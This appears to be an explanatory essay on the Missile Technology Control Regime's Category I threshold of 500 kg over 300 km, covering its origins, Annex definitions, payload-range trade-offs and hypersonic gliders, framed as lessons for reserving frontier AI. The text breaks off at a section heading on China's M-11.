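# Category I of the Missile Technology Control Regime: the 500 kg and 300 km threshold and its lessons for reserving frontier AI

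## The regime, its two categories and where the numbers came from

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement in which 35 partner states limit their exports of missiles, drones and rockets that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Seven industrial governments announced it in April 1987. Its strictest rules cover Category I, a class built around unmanned systems that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. The partners have agreed to refuse Category I exports except on rare occasions.

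Governments that wanted to reserve the most capable AI systems for a single international body would face a similar drafting problem. They would need a threshold, set in measurable quantities, that officials in many countries could apply to actual cases. Category I is such a threshold and has been in use for nearly forty years.

### A policy without a treaty

The MTCR rests on two documents. The Guidelines are a short political text on how partners will treat export applications, and the Annex is a technical list of the equipment, software and technology that partners control. Neither is a treaty. Each partner writes the controls into its own export law and makes its own licensing decisions. The U.S. government published the first Guidelines in *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1987) and reserved every decision to transfer an item to its own "sole and sovereign judgment".

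In the mid-1990s Richard Speier, who had worked on the regime for ten years at the Pentagon, described it in *A Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for Missiles?* as a common policy with no formal mechanism for enforcement or verification. He thought this a strength, and explained that the founders wanted room to tell acceptable missiles from dangerous ones, since anti-tank and air-defence missiles are often stabilising. That judgement is subtler for components. Parties to a treaty, he argued, usually insist that whatever the text does not prohibit is permitted.

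The regime has few formal institutions. Ozga (1994), in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, described a plenary at least once a year, where partners trade intelligence on missile programmes, and technical meetings that refine the Annex. France does the administrative work and serves as point of contact. Earlier, the host of the next meeting appears to have done this job, since Canada offers to do both in the British file summarised in NonPro Archive's *Pages 97-99 from FCO 46-8067* (2023). Admitting partners and changing the Annex require consensus. The records are confidential because the partners share intelligence.

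Any such scheme has a commercial weakness, because a partner that refuses a sale may lose the order to another partner. The partners therefore tell one another about refusals and follow a "no undercut" policy, under which the others agree to deny an item once one of them has denied it. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a critical paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls the policy prudent but grants that it still leaves room for mischief.

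Penalties exist only in national law. A US sanctions law in force since 1990 targets foreign firms and agencies that contribute to the spread of Category I systems, but it exempts transfers that a partner government has approved. Speier (1997), in *Prepared Statement by Richard Speier Before the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee Hearing*, pointed out that the regime also had no procedure for expelling a member. He was thinking of Russia, which had joined in 1995 and whose firms, according to press reports soon afterward, were helping Iran build missiles.

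### Partners and outsiders

The founders meant the MTCR to be a common policy among the major possessors of missile technology. From 1989, they set out to expand it to the rest of NATO, the European Community and the European Space Agency, along with Australia and New Zealand. Some of the newcomers had little missile industry to control. Ozga found that Ireland and New Zealand joined partly to avoid being used as transit points. By 1997, the regime had 29 members. Bowen (1997) noted in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* that four of them (Argentina, Brazil, Russia and South Africa) had once been its targets. The regime now has 35 members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*.

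A state can also follow the Guidelines without joining the regime, as an "adherent". Any government may declare itself one, and each partner decides whether to believe the declaration. Adherents have no seat at the partners' meetings and no access to their shared intelligence.

China is the most important supplier outside the regime. It sells drones abroad without the end-use conditions that the United States attaches to its own drone exports. China and Israel have both declared support for the Guidelines without becoming partners. North Korea and Iran are also outside the regime, and according to CSIS both now supply missile capabilities to Russia. So in late 2026 Russia, a partner that can veto the regime's decisions, is a customer of two states whose programmes the regime was supposed to slow.

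The partners still meet. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, their experts gathered in Switzerland in October 2022 to discuss changes to the Annex and the growth of commercial space firms. But the United States, which started the regime, now interprets it less strictly. In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review exports of certain large drones the way it reviews exports of fighter aircraft, without the presumption of denial.

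### Category I and Category II

Category I is a short list of complete systems that meet both the 500 kg and 300 km thresholds, whether ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, space launchers, research rockets or drones. It also covers their major subsystems, such as rocket stages, re-entry vehicles, engines and guidance sets, and the facilities that make them. The partners apply a "strong presumption" of denial to exports of these items, whatever the buyer's stated purpose, and do not authorise exports of the production facilities at all.

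Everything else in the Annex is Category II, including propellants, structural materials, flight instruments, test equipment and software. Most of it has ordinary civil uses, and licensing officials decide applications case by case. According to the MTCR's website, Category II now also includes complete systems that can fly 300 km or more but do not meet the Category I threshold. For example, a drone that can carry a 100 kg camera 1,000 km but cannot carry 500 kg for 300 km is in Category II.

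If Category I keeps a government from buying a missile, or a factory for one, the government has to assemble its missile from smaller parts. This is slow and difficult, and Category II gives the partners a chance to notice the purchases. An official reviewing a Category I application refuses it by default and needs an exceptional reason to approve it. Category II has no such default unless the official concludes that the item is meant for delivering weapons of mass destruction.

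### From American policy to a seven-nation announcement

In the 1950s and 1960s the United States helped space and research-rocket programmes in India, Brazil and Pakistan, among others. Opinion shifted in the mid-1970s, when the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), then a separate arm of the US government, began to question whether surface-to-surface missiles should be treated like other conventional arms. Its officials outlined two options: the United States could assist only countries that promised to use their rockets peacefully, or it could organise export controls among suppliers. During arms-transfer talks with the Soviet Union in 1978 and 1979, they also tried out a list of "weapons of ill repute", with ballistic missiles at the top, but nothing came of it.

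Several events then made the matter urgent. South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978, Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979, and India launched its own space rocket in July 1980. Several countries with rocket programmes also had nuclear programmes that worried Washington. ACDA warned in its 1980 annual report, which Bowen quotes, that a buyer could acquire American missile technology "component by component" through normal commercial licensing.

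President Reagan turned the worry into policy on 30 November 1982. In the White House's *Nuclear Capable Missile Technology Transfer Policy* (1982), he told agencies to hinder the spread of nuclear-capable missiles and to seek the cooperation of other supplier nations. Friends and allies could get exemptions case by case. The directive defined a nuclear-capable missile without using numbers, as any unmanned vehicle that someone could reasonably modify to carry a nuclear warhead "a significant distance", meaning beyond the immediate tactical area. This definition was adequate as a statement of intent, but it gave licensing officers little help in deciding applications.

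CSIS dates the start of the international talks to 1982, the year of the directive. The New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* dates it to 1983 and lists five participating governments (the United States, Britain, France, West Germany and Italy), with Canada and Japan joining them for the announcement.

Two disputes took up much of the time, the first over the form of the agreement. A former State Department official recalled in the blog post *MTCR* (2018) that Richard Perle at the Pentagon wanted a restrictive treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The allies objected that developing countries already resented the NPT as discriminatory and would resent a missile version too. They were also tired of American pressure in COCOM, the Western committee that controlled exports to the Soviet bloc, and did not want to face it in a second forum. A club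 of suppliers was easier to accept. The post is a late recollection and its dates are unreliable. It places the deal after the Reagan administration had left office, when the administration still had about 21 months left. Speier, who worked on Perle's side of the argument, wrote that a treaty was rejected because of the need for flexibility. The two men's accounts agree better on COCOM. Speier wrote that the founders had seen how much bureaucratic effort it consumed and did not want to build another.

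The other dispute was over space launchers. European countries built launcher parts in several states, shipped them around the continent for assembly and sent the finished rocket to South America. They did not want missile controls to interfere with this. All seven governments took about 18 months to accept that a launcher and a ballistic missile use interchangeable hardware, and that the rules had to treat them alike.

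The regime was announced on 16 April 1987. In its statement (Reagan Library, 1987), the White House stressed that common guidelines and a common list would keep any of the seven members from gaining or losing commercially. France, Italy and West Germany did not publicly announce their participation. Ozga reports that the MTCR's restrictions were at first "virtually identical" to existing US export restrictions, so the other members had largely adopted American rules.

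Neither the Soviet Union, the main exporter of complete missiles, nor China took part. American officials said it was simpler to settle terms among close allies first and invite others later. Bowen thinks it more probable that Washington expected Moscow to be uninterested or hostile, since missile sales brought the Soviet Union money and influence. Even when the partners began to recruit, they did not expect the Soviet Union to become a full member. According to the British file, they hoped to persuade it to apply measures "with comparable effect".

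### Why 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres

The 500 kg and 300 km figures predate most of the negotiation. *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Speier, 1995) is a first-hand history of the talks, and CSIS reprints its passage on the meeting that produced the figures. On 3 June 1983, a Defense Department working group tentatively defined the missiles it thought desirable to control as those that could carry at least 500 kg to at least 300 km, with a circular error probable of 10 km at full range, meaning half the shots would land within 10 km of the target.

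The payload figure came from a staff member of Z Division, the group at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory that studied nuclear proliferation, who estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear state was likely to develop in the "medium-term future" would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. A first bomb tends to be crude and heavy. The working group chose 500 kg, near the bottom of the range, so the threshold would cover missiles able to carry almost any such weapon. This left a small gap from the start, because a missile below the threshold could still carry a weapon weighing between 450 and 500 kg. The estimate was also a forecast about particular countries and was not presented as permanent.

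The group chose the range by looking at a map of Korea, the most compact theatre to which it expected nuclear-capable missiles to spread. A planner there would want to keep launchers well back from the demilitarised zone and still hit targets well beyond it, which required a range of about 300 km. The group based the accuracy figure on a 20-kiloton weapon, about as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, used against a spread-out city. Missing by more than roughly 10 km would significantly reduce the damage. Accuracy was then dropped from the test for complete systems, and the 1987 summary of the Annex gives only payload and range for them.

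Bowen says that 300 km referred primarily to distances in the Middle East. Speier's account of where the figure started is preferable because it is specific and he was closer to the decision, though by 1987 most of the partners may well have had the Middle East in mind. The foreword to Speier's history warns that he disliked the State Department, but that has no obvious bearing on his account of a meeting inside the Pentagon. In his 1997 testimony, Speier named no region and spoke only of "the most compact theaters".

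Some evidence also suggests that convenience helped keep the 300 km figure in place. A Canadian government release, which Ozga summarises, gives the familiar strategic reasons and adds that 300 km was a "convenient, workable, and achievable" limit around which governments could build export controls. The release cannot show how the Pentagon group arrived at the figure in 1983, because it is one partner's justification, published after the fact, and Canada seems to have come late to the talks.

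The regime left out manned aircraft for the same practical reasons, although they can also deliver nuclear weapons, often more accurately than the missiles of the time. At the press conference in 1987, an administration official argued that missiles were worse because of their speed and surprise, but he also said there was "no feasible way" to bring comparable controls to the world aircraft market, which had existed for decades and turned over tens of billions of dollars a year.

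The market for complete missiles was much easier to close. According to CSIS, the Soviet Scud was the only widely spread ballistic missile above the threshold in 1987. The rules also left existing cooperation alone, including American sales of Trident missiles to Britain. The seven founders were therefore giving up little existing trade in finished missiles, which probably helped them agree on 500 kg and 300 km more than any estimate of warhead weight could have.

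## What counts as Category I

Category I consists of two entries in the Annex, Item 1 for complete systems and Item 2 for their main subsystems. Most of the hard cases depend on the definitions that precede these entries. The current text is the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (14 March 2024). The partners changed only an entry on a high-strength steel in that edition, so the wording of Items 1 and 2 is older.

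The partners do not seem to have revised the text since. In December 2025 the MTCR's website still listed a version from spring 2024 as current. The European Union copies the regime's decisions into its export law, and its *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) cites the March 2024 text as its source on missiles. According to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, the EU's next update, in 2026, followed decisions by three other export-control groups.

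### Complete systems

Item 1 has two hardware entries, both limited to systems that can deliver at least 500 kg to a distance of at least 300 km. The first covers complete rocket systems, including ballistic missiles, space launch vehicles and sounding rockets (which carry instruments into the upper atmosphere and fall back without reaching orbit). The second covers complete unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs), including cruise missiles, target drones and reconnaissance drones.

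A system falls in Category I only if it can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km on the same flight. A drone that can carry 500 kg for 200 km, or 100 kg for 400 km, is not in Category I because it can't meet both thresholds at once.

The rest of Item 1 covers what a buyer would need to make or operate such systems: production facilities, the software that runs them, the software that coordinates a missile's subsystems in flight, and "technology". The partners define technology as specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, including blueprints and training. The US Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) Annex Handbook* (2017), an unofficial guide for export officials, notes that a country can acquire such technology by sending students abroad. Basic research and published information are exempt.

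### How far a system can fly

The partners define range as the greatest distance a system can travel in stable flight, measured along the ground beneath its path. The definition also rules out several ways of calculating a shorter range.

Officials calculate range assuming full tanks, so a seller cannot lower it by delivering a missile with less fuel. For a rocket, they also assume the trajectory that takes it furthest, in still air and a standard atmosphere. This matters most for sounding rockets, which usually fly nearly straight up and land close to the launch site. On a flat Earth without air, a rocket fired at 45 degrees travels twice as far as it would climb if fired vertically. A sounding rocket that lifts its instruments to 150 km therefore has a range of roughly 300 km, even if it has only ever been fired vertically.

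To calculate a UAV's range, officials assume it flies one way at its most fuel-efficient speed and altitude. A reconnaissance drone that can fly 200 km out and 200 km back therefore has a range of at least 400 km, since someone using it as a weapon would not need it to return.

Operating limits do not count either. If a drone has fuel for 1,000 km but its radio link fails at 150 km, its range still counts as 1,000 km. The same goes for limits set by telemetry or the operator's own rules. A buyer can replace a radio or ignore a rule after delivery, but fitting a bigger fuel tank or a stronger motor means redesigning the vehicle.

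### What counts towards 500 kg

Payload is the total mass a system can carry or deliver that it does not use to maintain flight, so it excludes wings, engines and fuel. The items included depend on the kind of vehicle, and the partners have written a separate list for each.

| System | Mass that counts as payload |
|---|---|
| Ballistic missile whose re-entry vehicle separates | The whole re-entry vehicle with its guidance and countermeasures; the munition; fuzing and firing devices; removable supports; decoys; the "bus" that releases the re-entry vehicles, except parts that the other stages need |
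| Ballistic missile that stays in one piece | The munition; fuzing and firing devices; supports and countermeasures that come off without weakening the structure |
| Space launch vehicle | Satellites and other spacecraft; the adapters that hold them; small motors that move them to their final orbit |
| Sounding rocket | Instruments, recorders and transmitters for the mission; removable recovery gear such as parachutes |
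| Cruise missile | The munition; fuzing and firing devices; removable supports, countermeasures and equipment that alters the missile's signature |
| Other UAV | Everything on the cruise missile's list, plus mission equipment such as cameras and removable recovery gear |

A re-entry vehicle is the heat-resistant shell that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. It counts toward the payload only if it separates from the missile before re-entry. Suppose a 400 kg warhead sits inside a shell that weighs 150 kg with its electronics. If the shell separates, the payload is 550 kg. If the missile comes down in one piece, the shell counts as part of the airframe, and the payload is 400 kg plus some fittings. The same warhead can therefore put one missile above the 500 kg threshold and leave another of similar size below it.

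The definitions repeatedly specify that supports count toward the payload only if they are removable, because removing them leaves room for a heavier warhead. A bracket that a mechanic can unbolt therefore counts, while a rib that holds the fuselage together does not, because it has to stay in place.

### Why purpose and brochures do not matter

Both hardware entries in Item 1 use the words "capable of". The terminology section of the MTCR Annex defines these words to cover equipment that is suitable for a purpose, even if no one has configured, modified or specified it for that purpose. The Annex gives the example of a memory circuit built to military specifications, which is capable of working in a missile guidance system.

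For a complete system, an official therefore does not need to know what the buyer intends. Brockmann and Stefanovich stress in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Systems and Hypersonic Cruise Missiles* (2022) that the partners chose the wording deliberately. A missile can fall under the controls even if its maker never designed it for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon and nobody has evidence that the buyer wants one. Reagan's 1982 directive had required a judgement about whether someone could "reasonably" modify a vehicle to carry a nuclear warhead, and the Annex replaced that judgement with a calculation.

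A system's advertised performance matters no more than its purpose in deciding whether it is Category I. According to the US Government's handbook, a missile's inherent capability may differ considerably from the manufacturer's specifications. Its example is a space launcher sold for putting satellites of less than 500 kg into orbit. Because reaching orbit takes far more energy than covering a ground distance of 300 km, the same rocket might carry more than 500 kg over that shorter distance. A separate rule in the Annex also requires officials to account for a system's ability to trade payload for range.

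Intent matters elsewhere in the regime. Under the Guidelines, governments should presume against exporting any missile, listed or not, that they judge to be meant for weapons of mass destruction. Intended use can therefore tighten the treatment of a small missile, but it cannot move a large one out of Category I.

### Engines, guidance sets and other subsystems

Item 2 covers complete subsystems "usable in" the systems of Item 1, which the partners take to mean the same as "capable of". So a rocket stage built for a weather programme counts if it could be used in a missile. The item lists six kinds of hardware: rocket stages, re-entry vehicles with their heat shields and electronics, rocket motors and engines, guidance sets, steering systems that deflect a rocket's exhaust, and the mechanisms that arm and fire a warhead. Only the motors and the guidance sets have a general numerical limit.

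The limit for motors is a total impulse of 1.1 million newton-seconds. Total impulse is thrust multiplied by burning time, or equivalently propellant mass multiplied by exhaust speed. According to the US Government's handbook, a motor with an exhaust speed of 2,750 m/s reaches the limit with about 400 kg of propellant (400 × 2,750 = 1,100,000). Such a motor would be roughly 2 m long and half a metre across.

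The Annex gives no reason for this number, but a rough calculation ties it to the threshold for complete missiles. Without air, and over a distance short enough to treat the Earth as flat, a rocket needs a speed of √(*gR*) to travel a distance *R*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For 300 km this comes to about 1,700 m/s. The rocket equation gives the propellant a motor must burn to bring 500 kg to that speed:

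propellant = 500 kg × (e^(1,700/2,750) − 1) ≈ 430 kg

If the motor casing weighed nothing, the required impulse would be about 1.2 million newton-seconds, slightly above the Item 2 limit. A real rocket needs more because it also has to lift its casing and push through the air. Any single solid-fuel motor that can power a Category I missile should therefore exceed the limit. A builder can keep each motor under the limit by clustering smaller ones, but according to the handbook, a cluster performs worse for the same mass.

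A guidance set works out where the missile is and how fast it is moving, then sends steering commands. It belongs in Item 2 if it can achieve an accuracy of 3.33% of range or better. That equals 10 km at a range of 300 km, the Pentagon working group's original figure, which the partners kept here as a percentage. The limit excludes only very crude equipment, since a guidance set that misses by 50 km at a range of 1,500 km still qualifies.

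Unlike Item 1, Item 2 takes some account of end use. A government may treat certain subsystems as Category II if the buyer states the end use and orders a quantity appropriate to it. This exception covers re-entry vehicles designed for non-weapon payloads, guidance sets designed for manned aircraft or for missiles with a range under 300 km, and steering and firing mechanisms designed for systems below the threshold. It also covers small liquid-fuel engines for satellites with a vacuum thrust of no more than 1 kilonewton. Without the exception, the navigation equipment of an ordinary aircraft could be classed as Category I.

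Category I applies a narrower test to factories than to hardware. Item 1 covers production facilities "specially designed" for Category I systems, and the partners define manufacturing equipment as specially designed for a component only if it cannot make other kinds of component. Assembly frames for a particular missile easily meet this test because they rarely fit anything else. A machine shop that can make both missile parts and pump housings probably does not. The regime's one absolute ban, on exporting Category I production facilities, therefore applies to a fairly small set of equipment.

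### When a part changes the class of the whole

If a system contains a Category I item, the whole system counts as Category I, "except when the incorporated item cannot be separated, removed or duplicated". This rule is meant to prevent exporters from selling a controlled motor by building it into a harmless product.

A research rocket that can lift only 200 kg does not qualify under Item 1. If its first-stage motor is well over the impulse limit, however, the rocket takes on the motor's category, because a buyer could unbolt the motor and put it under a different upper stage. The exception is hard to satisfy because it also requires that the part be impossible to duplicate. A manufacturer may be able to weld a part in so that removing it would destroy it, but a capable buyer can still take the product apart, measure the pieces and copy them.

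Read literally, the incorporation rule would put nearly every missile or drone that flies 300 km into Category I, however small its payload. Almost all of them have a guidance set more accurate than 3.33% of range, and much of that equipment would work in a larger missile. The partners cannot have intended that result, because they keep a separate entry in Category II (Item 19) for complete systems that reach 300 km without meeting the full threshold. In practice, governments must read "usable in" more narrowly than its definition suggests, or apply the incorporation rule selectively. Each government decides how, since each issues its own licences.

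### A missile one kilogram short

On a plain reading of Item 1, a ballistic missile that can carry 499 kg exactly 300 km is in Category II, because the threshold is "at least" 500 kg. A version that could carry one kilogram more would be in Category I, though the difference would not matter to a nuclear planner. Any numerical threshold separates some nearly identical cases, and the partners have not tried to soften this one with a margin or a grey zone.

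An official still has to check the seller's figures before accepting them. The seller may have left a removable bracket out of the 499 kg, or a fuzing device that the partners count as payload. The seller may also have calculated the 300 km range with half-empty tanks or a steep trajectory. If the true range with 499 kg aboard is 320 km, the missile can almost certainly carry 500 kg for 300 km, and it belongs in Category I.

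Even if a missile's range and payload figures are accepted as below the threshold, its motor could still put it in Category I. By the calculation above, a single solid-fuel motor that takes 499 kg to 300 km has an impulse over the Item 2 limit, and it could also power a missile that carries 500 kg. A government that applied the incorporation rule strictly would therefore class the whole missile as Category I. One that wanted the sale would answer that the partners created a lower category for just such missiles. The text supports both positions. The strict argument is weaker for a cruise missile with the same performance, because jet engines are in Category II and only the guidance set could put the whole missile in Category I.

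Most real cases near the threshold are easier to classify, because a missile is seldom close to both the payload and range limits. Brockmann and Stefanovich list Russia's air-launched Kinzhal with a range of up to 2,000 km and a warhead of about 480 kg, which is 20 kg below the payload limit. A missile with that much spare range could surely carry another 20 kg for 300 km, and its fuzing also counts towards the payload.

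### The fighter aircraft

Category I excludes manned aircraft, even though a modern fighter-bomber far exceeds both thresholds and can repeatedly carry several tonnes of weapons well beyond 300 km. Item 1 lists only rockets and unmanned vehicles, and the Guidelines exclude manned aircraft from the delivery systems they control. The founders left them out for practical reasons, chiefly the size of the existing aircraft trade.

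The exclusion extends to parts, since the MTCR Annex lets exporters ship certain controlled jet engines as part of a manned aircraft or in suitable numbers as spares. The concession for aircraft guidance sets has the same effect.

The exclusion for manned aircraft ends when the aircraft can fly without its pilot. According to the US Government's handbook, the UAV entry can include manned aircraft modified to fly autonomously, even if a person can still sit in the cockpit. Air forces convert old fighters into target drones, and a converted fighter that meets the threshold becomes a Category I system, although its engine, wings and bomb load have not changed. The partners also control the conversion software, both the part that connects the new equipment to the aircraft and the part that flies it. Otherwise a buyer could order a manned fighter and the software separately, then combine them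 into a large cruise missile without applying for one.

### Hypersonic gliders

The partners chose to exclude fighters from the test, but they have not agreed on how to classify hypersonic gliders. In a boost-glide system, a rocket accelerates a glider to more than five times the speed of sound and releases it. The glider then flies much of the way through the atmosphere, using lift to stay up and manoeuvre.

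The Annex does not define "ballistic missile", "unmanned aerial vehicle" or "re-entry vehicle", and it does not mention gliders. Which term applies to a glider determines how much of it counts as payload. For example, a 900 kg glider with a 200 kg warhead would exceed the 500 kg threshold if classed as a re-entry vehicle, because the whole glider would count as payload. If it were classed as a UAV, its body would count as airframe, and only the warhead and some fittings would count as payload. Brockmann and Stefanovich point out that a glider may carry no explosive and destroy its target by the force of impact, in which case its payload as a UAV could be almost nothing.

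It can fairly be argued that a hypersonic glider is a UAV, because it depends on lift and steers with control surfaces or small thrusters, while a traditional re-entry vehicle has almost no lift. The argument for calling it a re-entry vehicle is precedent. Some re-entry vehicles have been able to manoeuvre for decades, and the partners agreed long ago to keep treating them as re-entry vehicles. The American handbook names hypersonic gliders as a potential type of manoeuvring re-entry vehicle.

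The precedent seems the better guide because nearly all current glider designs are launched on a ballistic missile's booster, and because following it prevents a change of shape from reducing the calculated payload. Brockmann and Stefanovich also find that most of the technical arguments support it, but add that the decision is partly political because it requires consensus on strict restrictions for gliders.

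The dispute over whether a glider is a re-entry vehicle or a UAV matters less when a seller offers the booster and glider together. The booster is a rocket stage, and if it would suit a Category I missile, it is itself a Category I item. Under the incorporation rule, the whole system is then Category I too, whatever the glider is. The dispute matters more when a seller offers the glider alone to a country that already has boosters. If the glider is a re-entry vehicle, it is a Category I subsystem, and so are its heat shield and specially designed electronics, but if it is a UAV with a light warhead, it may be in Category II.

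In 2022, Brockmann and Stefanovich proposed that the partners add boost-glide systems to the examples of complete rocket systems, or state in a note that gliders are re-entry vehicles. The 2024 Annex included neither change. The omission leaves a small gap. *Hypersonic missiles*, a research paper in a series on the Hague Code of Conduct (a separate agreement on openness about ballistic missiles), finds that export controls already take most of this technology into account. Hypersonic cruise missiles, which fly under their own engine power, fit the existing entry for cruise missiles, and most current designs would exceed 500 kg. But gliders may be sold soon. The US Air Force was still developing its air-launched glider, the ARRW, in 2022 and has now ordered it into production, as Hoffmann (2026) reports in *This Week in Missiles, 29 October 2026*.

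### What a list of models would have missed

The partners could have controlled missiles by listing them by name. The list would have been short in 1987 because the Scud was the only widely spread ballistic missile above the threshold. Officials would not have had to calculate anything, and a seller could hardly have disputed whether a product was on the list.

A list of missile models would have fallen behind quickly. China deployed the DF-17, a boost-glide missile with a range of at least 1,600 km, in 2019, and North Korea first tested a missile it describes as a hypersonic glider in 2021. Each new model would have needed a new entry and the consent of every partner, now including Russia. A performance test applies to a new missile on the day someone offers it for sale. It also applies to a renamed export version and to a missile that its maker sells as a satellite launcher.

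Even so, the partners have to name the kinds of machine that the test measures and keep that list up to date. The gliders are one example, and rocket motors are another. The partners added gel-propellant motors when they revised the Annex in 2017, as Murphy (2017) reported on the regime's website.

The test also misses some dangerous weapons. According to the American handbook, re-entry vehicles weigh from just under 100 kg to about 1,000 kg, including the warhead. A state with light warheads can use missiles far too small for Category I. Brockmann and Stefanovich concede that 500 kg may suit modern warheads less well, but they think the threshold still covers most missiles and drones that could be destabilising. Their view is reasonable for a buyer working on a first, heavy bomb, the case the 500 kg figure was meant for, but less convincing for a buyer with an advanced nuclear programme.

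The test also covers many systems that have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. American officials say they do not plan to put nuclear warheads on any of their hypersonic missiles, yet these missiles face the same payload and range test as Russia's nuclear-armed ones. Category I can also include sounding rockets for atmospheric research, civilian satellite launchers, and the large high-altitude drones that circle above hurricanes for many hours to help forecasters track them. Even if a drone's operator promises never to arm it or fly it more than 200 km from base, the licensing official still has to work out how far it could carry 500 kg on a one-way flight with full tanks.

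## How payload can be traded for range

A missile's range depends on the load it carries, so its maker can choose which payload and range to advertise. A seller can list a heavy warhead and a range just under 300 km even if the same missile would carry 500 kg much farther. AI developers can make a similar trade between the computation they spend on training a model and on running it, but for rockets two short equations describe most of the effect.

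### Why a lighter load flies farther

A rocket gains speed by throwing gas out behind it. The rocket equation gives the total gain:

Δ*v* = *u* × ln(*m*₀ ÷ *m*₁)

Here Δ*v* is the speed gained, *u* is the exhaust speed relative to the rocket, *m*₀ is the rocket's mass at ignition, *m*₁ is its mass once the propellant has run out, and ln is the natural logarithm. The payload is part of both masses but makes up a larger share of *m*₁, so removing some of it raises *m*₀/*m*₁ and the rocket reaches a higher speed.

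A second formula turns speed into distance. On a flat Earth without air, an object launched at 45 degrees travels

*R* = *v*² ÷ *g*

where *R* is the range, *v* is the speed when the engine stops, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Because the speed is squared, a missile that is 10% faster flies about 21% farther.

A hypothetical missile has 1,000 kg of structure, 4,000 kg of propellant and an exhaust speed of 2,300 m/s, and is assumed to lose 800 m/s to gravity and air drag on the way up. With a payload of 1,100 kg, it weighs 6,100 kg at ignition and 2,100 kg when the propellant is gone. The rocket equation gives a speed of 2,300 × ln(6,100 ÷ 2,100), or about 2,453 m/s, before losses. Subtracting the losses leaves 1,653 m/s, and the range is 1,653² ÷ 9.81, or about 278 km. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

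| Payload | *m*₀ ÷ *m*₁ | Speed after losses | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 kg | 2.90 | 1,653 m/s | 278 km |
| 1,000 kg | 3.00 | 1,727 m/s | 304 km |
| 800 kg | 3.22 | 1,891 m/s | 365 km |
| 500 kg | 3.67 | 2,188 m/s | 488 km |

The missile clearly belongs in Category I because it can carry 500 kg for 488 km, but a brochure that lists only a 1,100 kg payload and a 278 km range would make it look exempt. Cutting the payload from 1,100 kg to 500 kg lowers the missile's mass at ignition by only 10% but its mass at burnout by 29%, which increases its speed by 32% and its range by 75%. The missile reaches 300 km with a payload of about 1,015 kg, so a buyer would have to remove only about 85 kg to cross the range threshold.

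The calculation treats the Earth as flat, and including its curvature would add about 20 km to the longest range in the table. It also ignores the height and downrange distance a real missile has gained by the time its engine stops. The losses would change with the load too, since a lighter missile accelerates faster and so loses less speed to gravity but more to drag. The equations show only whether the lighter missile has enough energy, not whether it would stay stable or survive a faster descent.

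Cruise missiles and drones gain less range from a lighter payload than ballistic missiles do. Their engines run for the whole flight and their wings hold them up, so, other things being equal, their range grows with the logarithm of the mass ratio, while a ballistic missile's range grows roughly with the square of that logarithm. With the mass ratios of the hypothetical missile, cutting the payload from 1,100 kg to 500 kg would add about 22% to an aircraft's range. Filling the empty warhead space with fuel can add more.

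### One sentence in the Annex

The partners dealt with all this in one sentence of the Annex's introduction. A government reviewing an application to export a complete rocket or UAV "will take account of the ability to trade off 'range' and 'payload'". The same applies to listed equipment, materials, software and technology that could be used in such a system.

On a graph with payload along the bottom and range up the side, each missile has a curve that slopes down to the right, because heavier loads travel less far. A seller can advertise any point on the curve, but under the trade-off rule the official checks whether the curve passes above or below the point at 500 kg and 300 km. Range can also be traded for payload. A missile advertised with 400 kg and 600 km may be able to carry 500 kg for 300 km, if it has room for the extra load and its structure can bear it.

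The rule includes no method of calculation, and "take account of" is vague. It surely covers a buyer who replaces a heavy warhead with a lighter one. It is much less clear whether it covers a buyer who also fits a longer propellant tank, because that changes how far the missile can carry a given payload. Each government decides for itself how much alteration to assume.

For years the partners also left range and payload undefined. The Annex of June 1996, attached to the United States Government's *Guidelines for Sensitive Missile-Relevant Transfers* (1993), contains the trade-off rule in nearly its present words but defines neither term. The October 1999 version doesn't define them either. The South African Department of Trade and Industry's *Declaration of Certain Missile Technology and Related Items as Controlled Goods* (2002) copied that version into national law without adding definitions,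 so South African officials had to weigh two undefined quantities against each other.

The rule also applies to Item 19, the Category II entry for complete systems that reach 300 km. Since that entry has no minimum payload, an official could in principle calculate the range of a nearly empty missile. Many missiles sold as 250 km weapons would then fall under Item 19, though the consequence would be milder than in Category I.

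### Iraq's longer Scud

The Soviet Scud-B shows why the founders could not rely on advertised ranges. It carries a warhead of roughly a tonne. Bowen gives its range as 280 km, while Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, gives 300 km and writes that the founders modelled their threshold on it. Speier's first-hand account, with its map of Korea, is better evidence for the threshold's origin. If Bowen's range is right, the most widely exported ballistic missile in the world would have fallen outside Category I if only its range with the one-tonne warhead had counted.

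Iraq traded payload for range during its war with Iran in the 1980s. Its Scud-Bs could not reach Tehran from Iraqi territory, while Iranian Scuds could hit Baghdad, which is much nearer the border. Iraqi engineers cut the warhead to about half its weight and lengthened the propellant tanks. The resulting missile, the Al Hussein, flew about 600 to 650 km. Iraq fired it at Tehran in early 1988 and at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991.

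The lighter warhead probably accounts for only part of the added range. Doubling a missile's range takes about 41% more speed, and the hypothetical missile gained only 32% when it lost more than half its payload. The added propellant presumably supplied most of the rest. The changes also made the missile less reliable, and many Al Husseins broke up as they fell back through the atmosphere.

The trade-off rule could not have prevented this conversion. The Soviet Union was outside the regime when it sold Iraq the Scuds, and a missile that carries a tonne for nearly 300 km is in Category I even before it is altered. Iraq then reduced its dependence on imports. Bowen and Porteous (1996), in *Ballistic, Cruise Missile, and Missile Defense Systems*, report that Iraq admitted to UN inspectors in 1995 that it had made Scud motors by reverse engineering and had flight-tested chemical warheads.

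### China's M-11

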